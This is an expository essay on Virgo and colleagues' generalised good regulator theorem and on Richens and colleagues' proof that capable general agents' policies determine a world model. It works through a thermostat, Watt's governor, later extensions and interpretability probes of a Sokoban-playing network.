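Virgo and colleagues drop the assumptions of the internal model principle and prove a theorem about all good regulators. They describe an agent and an environment that change in discrete steps, with no randomness. At each step, the agent's state determines its action. The environment changes in response and delivers a sensor value. That value and the agent's old state together determine the agent's new state.

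An observer chooses a good set, which contains the acceptable combinations of agent state and environment state. It can restrict the environment, as when a room has to stay between 19 and 25 °C, or the agent, as with an animal's body temperature. A regulating set is a non-empty part of the good set that the system never leaves once it enters. The agent is a good regulator if at least one such set exists.

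R can be turned into beliefs. For each agent state x, let

B(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R }

B(x) is the set of environment states that can accompany the agent's state x within R, and the observer treats it as what the agent believes when it is in x. Suppose the agent acts in state x, then receives the sensor value s and moves to state x′. For B to be a consistent belief map, B(x′) must contain every environment state that could follow from a state in B(x) after that action and would produce s. B(x′) may also contain other states, because Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget.

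Let N(x) be the set of environment states that, paired with agent state x, are in the good set. By the theorem, the agent is a good regulator with regulating set R if and only if B is a consistent belief map, B(x) lies inside N(x) for every x, and B(x) is non-empty for at least one x. In psychological terms, the agent updates its beliefs properly and always believes that its goal is met.

The proof is short because B is R grouped by agent state. R is non-empty exactly when some B(x) is non-empty. R lies inside the good set exactly when each B(x) lies inside N(x). R is closed under the dynamics exactly when, whenever the agent considers y possible, it considers the state that follows y possible at the next step, which is what consistency requires.

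### A thermostat with three sets of beliefs

One reader of *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* objected that a room thermostat regulates temperature "without modelling or learning anything". Virgo and colleagues' theorem covers thermostats, and a simple thermostat shows what "having a model" means in the theorem.

Temperatures run from 1 to 4. The thermostat is in state "heat", which raises the temperature by one, or "rest", which lowers it by one, and the temperature stops at the ends of the scale. The thermostat then senses the new temperature and heats next if it is 2 or less. All four temperatures are acceptable. At least three regulating sets are available:

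| Regulating set | Belief in state "heat" | Belief in state "rest" |
|---|---|---|
| (heat, 2), (rest, 3) | 2 | 3 |
| (heat, 1), (heat, 2), (rest, 3), (rest, 4) | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 |
| All eight pairs | 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 1, 2, 3 or 4 |

With the first set, the observer treats the thermostat as certain of the temperature. Heating at 2 leads to 3, so it rests, and resting at 3 leads back to 2, so it heats. With the set of all pairs, the observer treats the same thermostat, with the same goal, as always wholly ignorant of the temperature. This second interpretation is valid because forgetting is permitted, so when the thermostat senses a 3, the observer can attribute to it a belief that ignores the reading.

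The observer cannot attribute just any belief to the thermostat. Suppose we say it believes the temperature is 3 when it heats and 2 when it rests. Heating at 3 leads to 4, and the thermostat then rests, believing the temperature is 2 when it is 4, so this map is inconsistent. A stricter goal narrows the options further. If only 2 and 3 are acceptable, the set with two pairs is the only regulating set left, and every observer who accepts that goal has to attribute certainty.

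But this certainty does not depend on the sensor. If a timer that alternates between heating and resting replaces the sensor, and the machine starts at (heat, 2), it runs through the same cycle with the same "certain" beliefs, although it receives no information. From (heat, 1), however, the timer machine alternates between 1 and 2 forever, while the thermostat reaches the cycle of 2 and 3 within two steps from any start. The set with four pairs captures this difference, because it is a regulating set for the thermostat but not for the timer machine. In that reading, a thermostat that heats from "1 or 2" expects 2 or 3, and the sensor distinguishes between them.

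### What remains of the slogan

Virgo and colleagues give a doorstop as an extreme case. It has a single state and holds the door by being there. Their theorem assigns it an unchanging belief that the door's state is somewhere in R. They call such a model trivial and see little reason to take it seriously. A detective, at the other extreme, questions witnesses and eliminates suspects. The detective's internal state changes with the evidence, so the attributed beliefs follow what the detective has found out.

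The observer chooses which part of the world to treat as the agent, what to regard as its goal, and how it achieves that goal (the regulating set). Virgo and colleagues suggest that one might reduce this freedom by studying every possible choice at once, scoring some choices as better than others, or taking an organism's continued existence as its goal.

I think the result replaces the slogan rather than rescuing it. Conant and Ashby wanted to tell engineers that they had to build a model and neuroscientists that they would find one. The theorem of Virgo and colleagues shows that an observer can *interpret* any good regulator as having a model. Because this is an equivalence, saying that a regulator has a model in this sense adds nothing to saying that it regulates, and doesn't tell us what is inside it. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should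 always begin with a model. The interesting question becomes how far the attributed beliefs depend on the agent's state and on what it senses, and they do not yet have a measure of that.

The theorem applies to the governor only by analogy, because it covers deterministic systems in discrete time and the governor's arms move continuously. Suppose the load in the worked example is constant, somewhere between 0.9 and 1.1 N·m, and any speed from 9 to 11 rad/s is acceptable. The settled states of the machine then form a regulating set. The theorem assigns arms at rest at 60° the belief that the load is 1 N·m and the speed is 9.9 rad/s. This belief is about the present and involves no expected angle. It is close to Bechtel's reading of the arm angle as a stand-in for speed.

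The same regulating set exists even when the governor has too little friction. A perfectly settled engine stays settled, like a pencil balanced exactly on its point, so a governor that would surge at the slightest disturbance still counts as a good regulator. Friction matters only if the observer requires the regulating set to include small displacements from the settled state, because with too little friction these grow and may carry the engine out of the acceptable range.

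## Must a capable agent contain a world model?

A regulator has one goal, and the theorem of Virgo and colleagues lets an observer attribute beliefs to it regardless of its internal structure. AI researchers are more interested in agents that can pursue many goals, including some they weren't trained on. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that the choices of such an agent reveal how its environment actually works.

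The term "world model" has no settled meaning. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people use it for learned simulators, video generators and much else, and that even an agent's policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions, based on what it has observed and, here, the goal it is given. Richens and colleagues use the term narrowly, for an approximation of the probabilities that actions lead from one state to the next.

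### The theorem

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Let P be the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. These probabilities never change, and the agent always sees the current state. Some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other.

The simplest goals are to bring something about now, at the next step, or eventually. Several of these can be sub-goals in a sequence that the agent must complete in order, and a goal can offer alternative sequences. The goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A good robot will compare its chances of completing the repair with its chances of finding the engineer.

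The agent's policy is deterministic, and it has a failure rate δ. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time. Anyone who has its policy can then compute an estimate P̂ such that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

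For P = 0.5 and δ = 0, the bound is about 0.71 at depth 2 and 0.07 at depth 101. The bound at depth 2 is uninformative, because any estimate between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the true value. Greater depth can compensate for a lower success rate. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate also gives a bound of 0.07 if it maintains that rate up to depth 1,001. The bound is less informative for rare events. If P is one in a thousand, the bound for a perfect agent at depth 101 is more than four times P, so the agent may contain almost no information about that event.

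### How to read a probability from an agent's choices

Suppose a push opens a sticking door with probability 0.7. An outsider who doesn't know this figure can get it from the agent by offering a choice between two tasks. Both require the agent to push the door ten times, returning to it after each push. In one task the door must open at most k times, and in the other more than k times. Each task begins with a different action, so the agent's first move shows which one it has chosen.

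There is no deadline, so a competent agent always gets back to the door, and the only uncertainty is how often the door will open. The agent's best chances are:

| k | Door opens at most k times | Door opens more than k times |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

A perfect agent chooses "more than k" up to k = 6 and "at most k" from k = 7, so the outsider divides 7 by the 10 pushes and estimates a probability of 0.7. The agent would switch at the same k for any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 50 pushes, the range narrows to 0.69 to 0.71. Each push adds two sub-goals, one for returning and one for the outcome, and the first action adds another, so 50 pushes correspond to depth 101.

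The switch is harder to locate when the agent is less competent. If δ is 0.5, the agent may choose any task with at least half the better task's chance of success. At k = 6 and k = 7 it can choose either task, so the outsider's estimate could be 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome yields the whole transition model.

### Short-sighted agents and agents with one goal

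An agent whose goals all concern the next step doesn't need to know any of these probabilities. If it chooses action a over action b, then a is at least as likely to work, but the choice doesn't show how likely either is. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is perfect, its choices put no limits on any single probability. They consider a world in which all actions have the same effect. Every choice in that world is optimal for a next-step goal, whatever the probabilities are, so no set of choices can rule out any value.

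Watt's governor falls outside the theorem for another reason. It has one fixed goal and no input for changing it, so nobody can offer it the choice between tasks. A policy for a single goal does carry some information about its environment, and *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?* calculates the amount for an agent that maximises one reward. If every environment is equally likely beforehand, the policy for an environment with 20 states and five actions carries about 46 bits, which is very little compared with the environment's 1,900 independent transition probabilities. Similarly, somebody who knew only that the governor steadies engines could infer from its linkage that closing the valve slows an engine, but not by how much.

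### Testing and extending the result

Richens and colleagues tried the extraction on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps. For goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 after 500 steps and 0.034 after 10,000.

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The average error still fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed at or below 4%. Asking deeper questions hardly reduced the error for the least experienced agents, which was still 0.155 at depth 600. The procedure recovers what an agent has learned, including its mistakes.

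However, all these agents were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them, although the extraction procedure used only its choices. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent that has one, but it doesn't test whether an agent built without a model acquires one.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided that δ is below ½. An agent that chose between the two tasks by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, because the two tasks' chances add up to one. Its choices would therefore meet a limit of ½ while revealing nothing. Below ½, the error still shrinks as 1/√n, but the bound on it is looser. For P = 0.5, δ = 0 and 50 tries, the bound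 is 0.11 instead of 0.07.

Cifuentes also extends the result to environments that the agent cannot fully observe (POMDPs), but this extension is weaker than it sounds. It covers a world in which all states look the same to the agent. Because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline, the agent can act at random until it has taken action a in state s often enough. Only its first action, the choice between the tasks, requires any knowledge, and it may achieve its goal without detecting that it has. If the goals referred to the agent's observations, the result could fail, because in a world where all states look the same, the best policy wouldn't depend on the transition probabilities. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, by Goyal and Yadav, instead recovers a model of the agent's observations, assuming that the environment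 resets between episodes.

### Agents that are good at some things

Few real agents are equally competent at every goal up to some depth. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no guarantee of equal competence can hold at every depth for an imperfect deterministic agent whose action depends only on the current state and the goal. The proof strings together copies of a goal at which the agent is imperfect. If the agent has 90% of the best possible chance of achieving one copy, and handles each copy the same way, it has less than half the best possible chance of achieving all seven copies in a string of seven, and under 1% of the best possible chance with 44.

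An agent without memory always fails when told to take action a in some state and later action b in the same state, because it takes the same action both times. This does not refute Richens and colleagues' theorem, which allows agents a memory. But errors can compound in agents with memory too, so an imperfect agent may not be able to hold δ steady as n grows. This weakens their remark that any δ below 1 permits an arbitrarily accurate model if n is large enough.

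Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. One of their two tasks requires exactly r successes in n tries, and the other requires exactly r + 1. The tasks are equally likely to succeed when P = (r+1)/(n+1), so the value of r at which the agent switches between them locates P on a grid with spacing 1/(n+1). For P = 0.5 and 50 tries, their error bound for a perfect agent is 0.01, compared with 0.07 from Richens and colleagues' general formula. But part of Lu and colleagues' bound does not shrink with more tries, and at δ = 0.2 their bound is 0.10, slightly worse than the 0.08 from the general formula.

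The procedure certifies a transition only if the true probability lies in the range that the agent's choices imply. The auditor must therefore already know the true probability or have a good estimate of it. The procedure teaches the auditor about the agent rather than the environment. In a 625-state maze, the agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were on certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when Lu and colleagues placed a pen and paper on uncertified ones.

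An agent that performs badly can mislead an observer. Suppose an agent faced with the sticking door switches at k = 3. A perfect agent would do this if the door opened 30% of the time, so an observer who assumes the agent is competent will estimate 0.3. But the door opens 70% of the time, and at k = 3 the agent has picked a task with a 1% chance of success over one with a 99% chance. Lu and colleagues state as a theorem that when an agent falls short, a false model can be constructed in which the same policy performs well. Their proof assumes that such a model exists and works out how wrong it must be. An observer cannot tell from the choices alone whether the agent has the wrong figure for the door or has the right one and plans badly.

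### Determined, stored and used

The false 30% resembles the governor's generative model, which describes an engine that returns to equilibrium by itself. In both cases an observer chooses a model that makes the behaviour look sensible. Representation theorems, the best known of which is the statistician Leonard Savage's, give a systematic way to do this. If an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality, it acts as if it were maximising expected utility under some beliefs. Richens and colleagues object that this shows nothing about what the agent has learned of its real environment, since an observer may be able to fit beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random.

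Unlike Savage's theorem, theirs assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment. An agent cannot keep succeeding at these goals unless its choices reflect the true probabilities, and anyone can check the recovered probability by pushing the door a thousand times and counting the outcomes. By contrast, no measurement of a steam engine could show that the governor's precision is 20 rather than 10.

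The observer still chooses what counts as a state, which goals to offer and which questions to ask. Somebody who distinguishes "open", "ajar" and "shut" will recover different probabilities from somebody who uses only "open" and "shut". But once the observer has chosen the states, the door's behaviour determines which probabilities are right. Richens and colleagues criticise Conant and Ashby for requiring too little in this respect, arguing that a deterministic policy is not meaningful evidence of a model.

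Richens and colleagues prove that a capable agent's policy *determines* the transition probabilities. This does not mean that the agent stores or uses those probabilities. They say that the theorem concerns a model "encoded in the agent's policy, not its specific use", for example in planning.

Suppose, for example, that an agent looks up its answers about the door in a printed list, which has "more than k" for every k from 0 to 6 and "at most k" for every k from 7 to 10. These entries imply that the probability is between 0.65 and 0.74. But no entry stands for the probability, and the agent never uses it to predict what the door will do.

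Such a list would be impossibly long if it covered all goals up to a large depth, because by Cifuentes's count the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. An agent of limited size would need a more compact method, and could calculate from stored probabilities instead. But the extraction requires competence at only a small set of goals. The environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. At 50 questions for each combination, the list would have 100,000 entries, which any computer could hold. The case for a stored model therefore depends on a limit on the agent's size, which the theorem does not assume.

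Richens and colleagues also write that the activations of a capable network must encode a world model, because the network's policy is a function of those activations. This is true of the activations across many goals taken together, but while the network is working on one goal, its activations need only determine the next action.

### Looking inside a network

Researchers have to examine an agent's internal states to find out whether it stores and uses a model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines those of a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. A wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. The network learned from 250 million moves and is model-free, meaning its designers did not build a world model into it.

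Bush and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to predict a particular feature from a network's internal state. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next enter it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe had 160 parameters and was trained on 3,000 episodes. On 1,000 other episodes, the probes did far better than probes that saw only the board. Their small size matters because a complicated probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) likewise restricts probes to simple functions to avoid trivial findings.

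The decoded directions usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. In one puzzle, the network's internal plan starts with a short route that is blocked, then changes to a longer one.

But a researcher may be able to decode information that the network never uses, as *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) points out. Bush and colleagues therefore also altered the internal plans, and could steer the agent into forming and carrying out plans they chose. Such edits have to be selective, because general damage to a network's state would also change its behaviour.

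*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes an earlier experiment of this kind on a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Li and colleagues decoded the board position from the network's activations. When they altered the position encoded there, the network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. This is good evidence that the network uses a stored representation of the board. That representation isn't a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense, because it describes a state, whereas their definition concerns how states change. The Sokoban plans are closer to one because they predict the effects of actions, but only for actions the agent is going to take.

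Richens and colleagues worry that such experiments risk circular reasoning. Researchers alter an internal state and count it as part of a world model if the agent then behaves as though the world had changed. But an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt implies that anyone who assumes an agent adapts this consistently has practically assumed that it already has a causal world model. This is not a serious objection to Bush and colleagues' experiment, because they tested whether their agent would respond consistently instead of assuming it would. The network could have ignored the edits or started to play badly.

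Richens and colleagues also raise a stronger worry, that because researchers choose which features to look for and train the probes to find them, it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent or in the probe. The probes given only the board partly address this, and the edits address it better, because a feature that existed only in the probe would give researchers no control over the agent's moves.

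The same kind of test works on the governor. If somebody lifts the arms by hand, the valve closes even though the engine has not sped up, so the machine uses the arm angle. Nobody could test the expected angle or the precision this way, because no part of the governor holds them.
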